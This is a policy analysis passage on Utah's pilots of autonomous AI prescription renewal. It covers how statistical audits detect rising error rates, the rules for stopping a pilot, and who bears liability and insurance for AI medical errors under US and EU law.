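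Nolla's pilot has fewer patients in its early stages than Doctronic's, but its AI has a harder task. Doctronic's AI starts from a clinician's diagnosis, whereas Nolla's has to decide whether the spots are acne. A first stage of 100 patients is too small to reveal rare errors. The best argument for such a small stage is that a cream is much less dangerous than a blood thinner, so errors would do less harm, but the AI could still be wrong fairly often.

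The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), improves on Doctronic's in several ways. It provides for outside auditors, vetted by the state, to validate the results statistically. Its 12-month trial begins when the service opens, so preparation does not use up trial time. It also forbids the company to disclaim liability for harm in its terms of service, which the state discovered was a problem only after Doctronic's launch.

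Utah's pilots now extend beyond these two. Legion Health has a 12-month agreement to renew psychiatric prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce justifies it by citing a shortage of mental health care in most of the state's counties. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) also mentions a pilot in physical therapy after childbirth. Two large hospital systems, University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health, have signed contracts to test AI tools and report back, according to *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (Utah News Dispatch, 2026).

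Utah is drafting permanent rules before any data from autonomous renewals has been published. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft bill of 24 November for the 2027 session. The bill would define meaningful review as a licensed provider's evaluation of the specific output for the specific patient before the patient receives it. Of Doctronic's phases, only the first includes meaningful review by that definition. The definition is useful because it would stop a company from describing a monthly sample as medical supervision of every patient. A sample can show whether the AI is getting worse, though how well it does so depends on its size.

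### What a random sample can detect

Suppose an AI in phase three handles 10,000 renewals a month, and auditors read a random 10 percent. If 0.1 percent of renewals contain a serious error, the sample of 1,000 will include one such renewal on average. If an update triples the error rate to 0.3 percent, the average rises to three.

The actual number varies from month to month by chance. When errors are rare and independent, the chance of finding exactly *k* of them in a sample with an average of λ is approximately

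*P*(*k*) = e^(−λ) × λ^*k* / *k*!

The auditors need a number that triggers an alarm. If they choose four, the chance of a false alarm in a normal month is 1.9 percent, or about one every four years. After the error rate triples, the chance of finding four or more is

1 − e^(−3) × (1 + 3 + 4.5 + 4.5) = 0.35

The audit therefore misses the change in nearly two months out of three. On average, it takes almost three months to detect the change, and the AI makes about 20 additional serious errors in each of those months.

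The auditors could set the alarm at three errors instead. They would then catch the change 58 percent of the time in any one month, but they would have a false alarm about once a year. A larger sample improves detection without this cost:

| Share of renewals read | Average errors found, before and after | Alarm at | False alarms per month | Chance of catching the change in one month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
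| 5% | 0.5 and 1.5 | 3 | 1.4% | 19% |
| 10% | 1 and 3 | 4 | 1.9% | 35% |
| 30% | 3 and 9 | 8 | 1.2% | 68% |
| 100% | 10 and 30 | 18 | 1.4% | 99% |

Doctronic's contract allows the company to read as little as 5 percent, which is the weakest design in the table. These figures all assume that auditors recognise every serious error they read. If they recognise only half, a 10 percent sample with the alarm set at four catches the change about 7 percent of the time.

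Combining several months of samples makes the change easier to detect, but it takes time. Over six months, a 10 percent sample would contain an average of 6 serious errors at the old rate and 18 at the new one. An alarm set at 12 errors would detect the change about 95 percent of the time. By then, the AI would have made about 120 more serious errors than it would have at the old rate.

The sample is much better at detecting common errors. If the share of renewals that physicians question rose from 9 to 15 percent, a sample of 1,000 would contain about 150 questionable renewals instead of 90, and the auditors would almost certainly notice within a month. An audit that tracks only agreement can therefore seem sensitive even though it can barely detect the errors that matter most.

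### Reading the risky cases first

Auditors can catch more of the serious errors with the same number of reviews by focusing on the drugs where such errors are most likely. Suppose that 300 of the 10,000 renewals involve blood thinners and a few other risky drugs, and that half of all serious errors occur among them. If auditors reviewed all 300 and a random 700 of the rest, they would find an average of about 5 serious errors in a normal month and 16 after the error rate tripled. An alarm set at 11 errors would catch the increase 93 percent of the time, with about as many false alarms as the plain 10 percent sample.

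This only works if the auditors have guessed correctly where the danger is. If the new errors all involved other drugs, the combined count would barely rise, and even a separate alarm for the random part would catch them only about a quarter of the time. The auditors still need the random part, because an update can create a fault that no one thought to look for. They should also read more cases after every update, and more cases involving any drug the company has just added. Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, hopes to add injectable drugs eventually. Physicians should review the first renewals of each one before the patient gets them.

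### Independent auditors and patient outcomes

The auditors should not depend on the company for their income. Nolla's contract requires the state to vet them, which is better than using the company's own physicians. But if the company picks auditors from a vetted list and pays them, they have the same conflict of interest as financial auditors. The state should therefore choose the auditors and charge the companies a fee. The auditors, not the company, should also draw the sample.

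Auditors also need to know what happened to the patients. Hospital admissions, later laboratory tests and records of who stopped taking a drug can reveal mistakes that looked reasonable in the notes. Nolla's contract makes this difficult because it requires the company to remove patients' identities from the individual data it shares for external validation. This protects privacy, but it prevents auditors from finding out whether a patient went to hospital. A state health agency could match the records first and then pass them to auditors without names.

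Measuring the AI's effect on health outcomes requires many patients. If 1 percent of patients who renew through a clinic have a drug-related hospital visit within three months, showing that the AI raises this to 1.5 percent would take about 6,100 patients in each group. Phases one and two of Doctronic's pilot would together provide 1,250. The people who choose a chatbot may also be younger or healthier than those who go to a clinic, a problem that the state's memorandum acknowledges. Utah could address this by initially offering the AI to a random half of eligible applicants and helping the others renew in the usual way.

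One well-described report can reveal a fault that would take a random sample months to find, although individual reports cannot show how common the fault is. Doctronic's contract already requires the company to give patients a way to complain to the state. But pharmacists refer their doubts to Doctronic's own physicians, so the state learns of those doubts mainly through the company. Pharmacists and emergency doctors should be able to report directly to the state, and the company should have to report any serious injury within days.

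### When to stop

Before it sees the results, the state should decide which ones would stop the pilot. By the time a problem appears, patients will rely on the service, the company will have investors to satisfy, and officials will have publicly praised the pilot. Each of them will find reasons to wait for another month of data, and a random sample will nearly always leave some statistical doubt to justify waiting.

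A workable rule would have two levels. If the AI causes one serious injury, or auditors find one serious error, physicians would go back to approving every renewal of that drug until someone finds the cause. If the monthly count reaches the alarm level, they would go back to approving every renewal of every drug. Missing or late data should count as a bad result, since otherwise a company with bad results could benefit from not reporting them.

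Physicians must also be able to take renewals back from the AI. At three minutes each, 10,000 renewals a month would take 500 hours. According to its contract, Doctronic has more than 100 physicians in Utah, so each would need to spend about five hours a month on renewals. A company that had let its physicians go after phase two could not do this, and its patients would run out of medicine while the state investigated. The contract should therefore require the company to keep enough physicians available for as long as the AI renews prescriptions.

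## Liability and insurance when no professional did the task

The fourth premise is that someone answers for the system's errors. Stopping a faulty system protects future patients, but someone still has to compensate those it has already harmed. When a doctor wrongly renews a drug, the injured patient can sue the doctor, whose insurer usually pays. When an AI wrongly renews a drug and no doctor looked at the request, there may be nobody legally at fault, even if the patient is seriously injured and has a complete record of the mistake.

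Michelle Mello told Marketplace that courts have not yet settled whether the company behind an AI takes on the doctor's responsibility, mainly because nobody has brought them the question. For now, the answer has to come from rules that judges developed for people and physical goods.

### One wrong renewal

Suppose a 70-year-old woman in Utah asks an AI to renew her prescription for apixaban, a blood thinner. She mentions that she has started taking ibuprofen for her knee, which makes serious bleeding more likely when combined with apixaban. The AI should send her request to a physician, but it renews the prescription and no physician reads the case. Two weeks later she is in the hospital with a bleeding stomach ulcer.

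A patient who bled while taking apixaban and ibuprofen could sue a professional for negligence. She would have to prove that the professional owed her a duty of care, did less than a reasonably careful colleague would have done, and that this failure caused her injury. Causation is hard to prove because some people bleed on apixaban even when it is the right drug for them. She would have to show that a proper review would probably have prevented her bleed, for example because a physician would have told her to stop the ibuprofen.

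Doctronic's autonomous service gives a patient a professional to sue, which many such services would not. Under Doctronic's *Terms of Service*, as they stood in November 2026, each Utah renewal "constitutes the practice of medicine" by a named physician, "whether or not that physician reviews" it. The physician would therefore find it hard to deny owing the patient a duty, but she must still show that the physician fell below the professional standard. Experts in malpractice cases usually testify about what careful doctors customarily do, and doctors have no settled custom about letting software renew prescriptions in their names. If the court instead compares the AI's decision with an ordinary renewal, the defence can argue that busy clinicians often renew drugs with little information, as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy did in its May memorandum.

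Utah's contract with Doctronic shields the named physician from discipline but not from lawsuits, so a physician could owe damages for a renewal they never saw. A physician considering the role should find out who would pay those damages.

The patient could also claim that the company itself was negligent because it tested the AI too little, ignored known faults or monitored it badly. The state's permission would not be a complete defence. The contract states that it is not an endorsement, and the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) describes the state's task as judging whether a company can use AI "safely enough to merit temporary regulatory relief". The patient's claim is strong if the company knew that its AI overlooked painkillers, but weak if the company tested the AI carefully and kept to the contract, because a rare mistake can happen even when nobody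 at the company was careless.

Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The patient still has to prove negligence or a defect, and the defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else caused it. The law would therefore add little to a claim against a careful company.

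Vicarious liability would suit her case better. An employer has to pay for an employee's negligence at work even if the employer did nothing wrong. But software is not a legal person and cannot owe anyone a duty of care, so the AI cannot be negligent in law and the company cannot be vicariously liable for it. *The Autonomous AI Physician* (Duffourc and Giovanniello, 2024) notes that malpractice law was not designed for "nonhuman doctors". A court could still hold the company liable by treating the AI's decision as if an employee had made it, or by giving the company a non-delegable duty towards its patients. Until a court does so, she has to show that a human was negligent. Doctronic's physicians also practise through affiliated medical companies, so a successful claim against a physician might extend only to that physician's affiliate and not to Doctronic.

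### Product liability in the United States

A patient who brings a product liability claim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect injured her, but she does not always have to prove that someone was careless. However, many American courts have treated software as a service or as information, which product liability rules do not cover. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the maker of the chatbot app Character.AI, but only to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than ideas expressed in it. Other courts do not have to follow that early ruling.

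If the court accepts that the AI is a product, the patient will often have to show that a safer design was feasible. That is easy in her case, because a fixed rule could refer every apixaban patient who mentions ibuprofen to a physician. It would be much harder if the AI had misunderstood a long, confused answer, because preventing that mistake might cause others.

Federal approval can weaken her claim too. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review, bars most lawsuits over the safety of a device's design. Most AI devices go through the 510(k) procedure instead, which generally doesn't protect their makers from such lawsuits. If Congress introduces a stricter federal review for autonomous AI, it should therefore say whether patients keep their right to sue.

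The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would further restrict claims against developers. Developers could not be sued for errors that occur when a learned professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses their AI to serve a client. To qualify, a developer would have to publish technical information about the system and its limits, and it would lose the protection if it acted recklessly. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

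The idea behind the bill is that a professional who understands a tool's limits can decide when to rely on it. That reasoning does not hold for autonomous use, and the bill should not apply to it. But a developer could argue that the physician named on the renewal was the professional using the tool. If a court agreed, the patient could sue only a physician who had never seen her request, and the developer would have a good reason to put a professional's name on everything.

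### The new European rules

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) classes software as a product and covers products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. According to its recitals, or explanatory paragraphs, this includes cloud software, and an AI developer counts as a manufacturer. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect or than the law requires.

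The same patient would have a much stronger claim under these rules. Once she had made a plausible case, the court could order the company to hand over relevant records, and it would presume a defect if the company refused. It would also presume a defect after an "obvious malfunction", which might well describe an AI that ignores a painkiller the patient has just mentioned. If she proved a defect and her injury was typical of it, the court would presume that the defect caused the injury. If technical complexity made proof excessively difficult, she would need to show only that a defect, or its link to her injury, was likely. She would not have to explain how the AI works. The company could try to rebut any of these presumptions.

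The company could not reduce its liability on the grounds that a pharmacist had also missed the problem, nor could it cap its liability by contract. It might owe less if the patient had hidden that they were taking ibuprofen. It would also be liable for faults it introduced in an update, and for a faulty language model it had bought from another company and built into its product. The supplier of that model could be liable as well.

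One recital lets a court find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. If courts apply this to software, a patient who proves a fault could spare everyone else who used the same version from proving it again.

Services and information remain outside the directive, but the boundary is uncertain. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case under the previous product liability directive. An Austrian newspaper column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was injured. The court held that inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. An AI that only advises a patient is closer to the newspaper than one that issues a prescription, because issuing a prescription does more than inform.

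The directive leaves a larger gap in law and accounting because it covers death, injury and damage to property or private data, but not purely financial losses. If an AI misses a court deadline and the client loses a claim worth €50,000, the client has to rely on a contract or national negligence law.

Patients also depend on their governments to put the directive into national law, because it does not by itself give them a claim against a private company. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*, a law firm's survey of progress in 2026, lists only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as having done so, with draft laws in another twelve countries. Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, five days before the deadline, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*. The Drug and Device Law Blog (2026) reports that national versions already differ on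 which defences companies can use and on when proof counts as excessively difficult.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to make it easier to prove negligence claims involving AI, including claims against a hospital or firm that used it. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October for new liability rules, and that a leading centre-right member replied that the AI Act was enough. The AI Act regulates how companies build and use AI, but it does not give an injured patient a right to compensation. In an interview in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Socialist member Brando Benifei discussed how hard it is to assign responsibility when several companies have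 contributed to one system.

### A doctor's standard or an error rate

In both negligence and product claims, a court needs a standard for deciding when an AI has made a mistake that warrants compensation. It could ask whether a reasonably careful doctor would have made the same decision for the patient, or whether the system's overall error rate is at least as low as doctors'.

Suppose an AI causes a serious injury in 1 of every 10,000 renewals and doctors cause one in 3 of every 10,000. The AI is three times as safe, but no careful doctor would have ignored the ibuprofen. By the doctor's standard the patient should receive compensation, and by the error-rate standard she should not. The opposite can happen with a system that is less safe than doctors:

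| | Mistake no careful doctor would make | Mistake a careful doctor might make |
|---|---|---|
| AI safer than doctors | Doctor's standard: pay. Error rate: don't pay | Neither standard: pay |
| AI less safe than doctors | Both standards: pay | Doctor's standard: don't pay. Error rate: pay |

Courts don't excuse an error because the person who made it has a good overall record. A surgeon with the best results in the state still owes damages for leaving a sponge inside a patient. If liability depended on the average error rate, the company would also have little financial reason to fix a known fault as long as that rate stayed within the limit.

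The best argument for using the error rate is that the doctor's standard could make a safer system more expensive. In a million renewals, the AI in this example injures 100 patients and doctors injure 300. If each injury costs $400,000 and the AI company compensates every injured patient, it pays $40 million, or $40 per renewal. Doctors would pay far less, because few patients sue them. A study of New York hospitals in 1984 found that fewer than 2 percent of negligent injuries led to a malpractice claim. If 2 percent of the 300 patients injured by doctors received compensation, the cost would be $2.4 million, or $2.40 per renewal.

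The AI's patients might well file claims more often, because Doctronic's contract with the state requires the company to log every decision point. AI mistakes also tend to differ from human ones, so a jury may find them harder to excuse. As a result, a company could abandon a service that was preventing two injuries for every one it caused.

That would be a bad outcome, but denying compensation to the 100 patients is a poor way to prevent it. The AI looks expensive in this example mainly because patients treated by doctors bear most of their own losses. A health service that wants the safer system could pay part of its insurance premium, and the injured patients would still be compensated. A system's error rate should determine whether it may operate, but each patient's compensation should depend on the quality of the decision made in their case.

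### Proposals for who should pay

Bressman and colleagues propose licensing AI much as doctors are licensed. According to Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, their plan would hold the supervising clinician and the institution liable for systems with a restricted licence or a riskier function, and developers would become liable as the AI gained more autonomy. This puts the cost of an error on whoever is best placed to prevent it, provided that the supervision is real. A doctor who has 18 seconds to approve each renewal cannot prevent many errors, even if the licence requires supervision.

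In 2019 the American Medical Association adopted a policy that developers of autonomous clinical AI must accept liability for system failures and misdiagnoses, and should carry medical liability insurance. The policy is sensible, although it also protects the association's members from lawsuits. Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company behind IDx-DR, has long argued that makers of autonomous diagnostic systems should accept this liability, and his company took out malpractice insurance.

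Developers don't control everything that can go wrong. At the London screening sites, a threshold that had worked on older images produced far too many recalls on new ones. If a hospital ignores the developer's instructions to check such a setting, the hospital should bear the cost. But a patient can't work out which of them was responsible. She should be able to claim from the organisation that treated her, which can then recover the money from the developer if the developer was responsible.

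Under strict liability, a company pays even if it was careful. The rule still needs a definition of an error, because apixaban causes some bleeding in patients who ought to be taking it. If companies had to pay for every bleed, they would stop renewing the drug for people who need it. A workable version would make the company pay whenever the AI made a decision that a careful doctor would not have made, even if nobody at the company had been careless. Vicarious liability would have the same effect if the AI were an employee. This rule would give the patient in the example a good claim.

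A compensation fund can help patients who cannot prove even that much. The United States has one for vaccine injuries, financed by a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. The new EU directive lets countries set up similar schemes for people whose claims fail because nobody is liable or the liable company is insolvent. A fund usually pays sooner than a lawsuit would, but if every company pays the same levy, a company with a dangerous system pays no more than its safer competitors. Regulators could reduce this problem by basing each company's levy on its audited error rate.

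Britain's rules for self-driving cars offer another model. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, a person injured by an insured car that was driving itself can claim from the insurer without proving a defect. The insurer can then pursue the manufacturer. A similar rule would suit prescription renewals, because insurers have the money and experts to argue with a software company and patients usually don't. It would depend on every service having enough insurance.

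### What Doctronic's insurance promises

*Utah tests AI to renew prescriptions without doctors* (Salivio, 2026) quotes Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz as saying "we will take the risk" if patients come to harm. *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's malpractice policy means the AI must meet the same legal standards as a doctor. But an insurance policy cannot impose those standards. It pays what the company legally owes, so the insurer may owe the patient nothing if a court finds no negligence and no defect. Doctronic has not publicly named the insurer or disclosed how much the policy covers.

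Doctronic's terms have improved. In March 2024, the company warned users that its service was "frequently incorrect" and did not practise medicine (Doctronic, 2024). The current terms still contain strong disclaimers for the free chatbot, but these do not apply to Utah renewals. Nor does the general cap on damages, which is the greater of $200 and what the customer paid in the past six months.

For renewals, the terms instead cap the company's liability at the limits of its insurance, where the law allows this, and patients bear any losses above those limits. Patients also agree to settle disputes individually through private arbitration, unless they opt out by letter within 30 days of registering or agreeing to the terms. They give up the right to bring a class action unless they opt out of that waiver too. If one faulty update injures 50 people who did not opt out, each may have to hire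 experts to prove the same fault. Someone with a $5,000 hospital bill probably won't do that, although they can still go to small claims court.

Utah could have prevented much of this. Its contract requires Doctronic to have adequate "financial resources" and to protect the state from any losses from the pilot, but it sets no minimum insurance for patients. The National Law Review describes such agreements as "not quite a safe harbor from all liability" and notes that Utah's law allows them to include restitution to users. Doctronic's contract includes no restitution scheme. English clients of an AI law firm are better protected, because the solicitors' regulator makes every law firm carry indemnity insurance, of at least £3 million per claim if the firm is a company.

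### Why insurers are cautious

An insurer can cover a thousand doctors because they rarely all make the same mistake in the same year. Suppose each has a 2 percent chance per year of a $400,000 claim. The insurer expects 20 claims a year, costing $8 million, and will rarely see more than 30. Suppose instead that an AI replaces all these doctors and has a 2 percent chance each year of a fault that injures 1,000 patients, each with a $400,000 claim. The average cost is still $8 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $400 million in a year when the fault occurs. Because one fault can injure many patients (a common-cause failure), the AI is much harder to insure than the doctors, even if it injures no more people on average.

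Insuring several AI companies doesn't fully spread the risk if their products use the same language model. Insurers also have no long record of claims to estimate the risk from, and small pilots cannot supply one. Doctronic planned to charge $4 per prescription renewal at first. If an injury costs $400,000, one injury in every 100,000 renewals would use up all the fees. By the rule of three, showing that injuries are rarer than that would take about 300,000 renewals without one.

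Some insurers have responded by excluding AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for some professional and directors' liability policies. A clinic that starts using autonomous AI may therefore find that its general liability policy excludes the AI and its malpractice policy covers only the work of its professionals. The clinic should get written confirmation of cover before the first patient uses the system.

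A licence for autonomous use should require insurance with a minimum amount per patient and a total that rises with the number of patients. Malpractice policies commonly pay up to $1 million per claim and $3 million a year, which may not cover a fault that affects many patients. With the 10 percent audit described earlier, a fault that tripled the rate of serious errors would cause about 60 additional errors before auditors noticed it. If a quarter of these errors injured someone, and each injury led to a $400,000 claim, the claims would total $6 million. A $3 million policy would cover half of that, and a start-up might be unable to pay the rest.

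Companies can also reduce these losses by releasing each update to 5 percent of patients first, so that a fault that shows up quickly injures far fewer people before someone stops it. Insurers could require this and charge less for independently audited systems. Governments may have to share the risk of the largest losses, as the United States does for terrorism insurance. They should charge for that support, since otherwise taxpayers would subsidise the systems most likely to injure many people at once.
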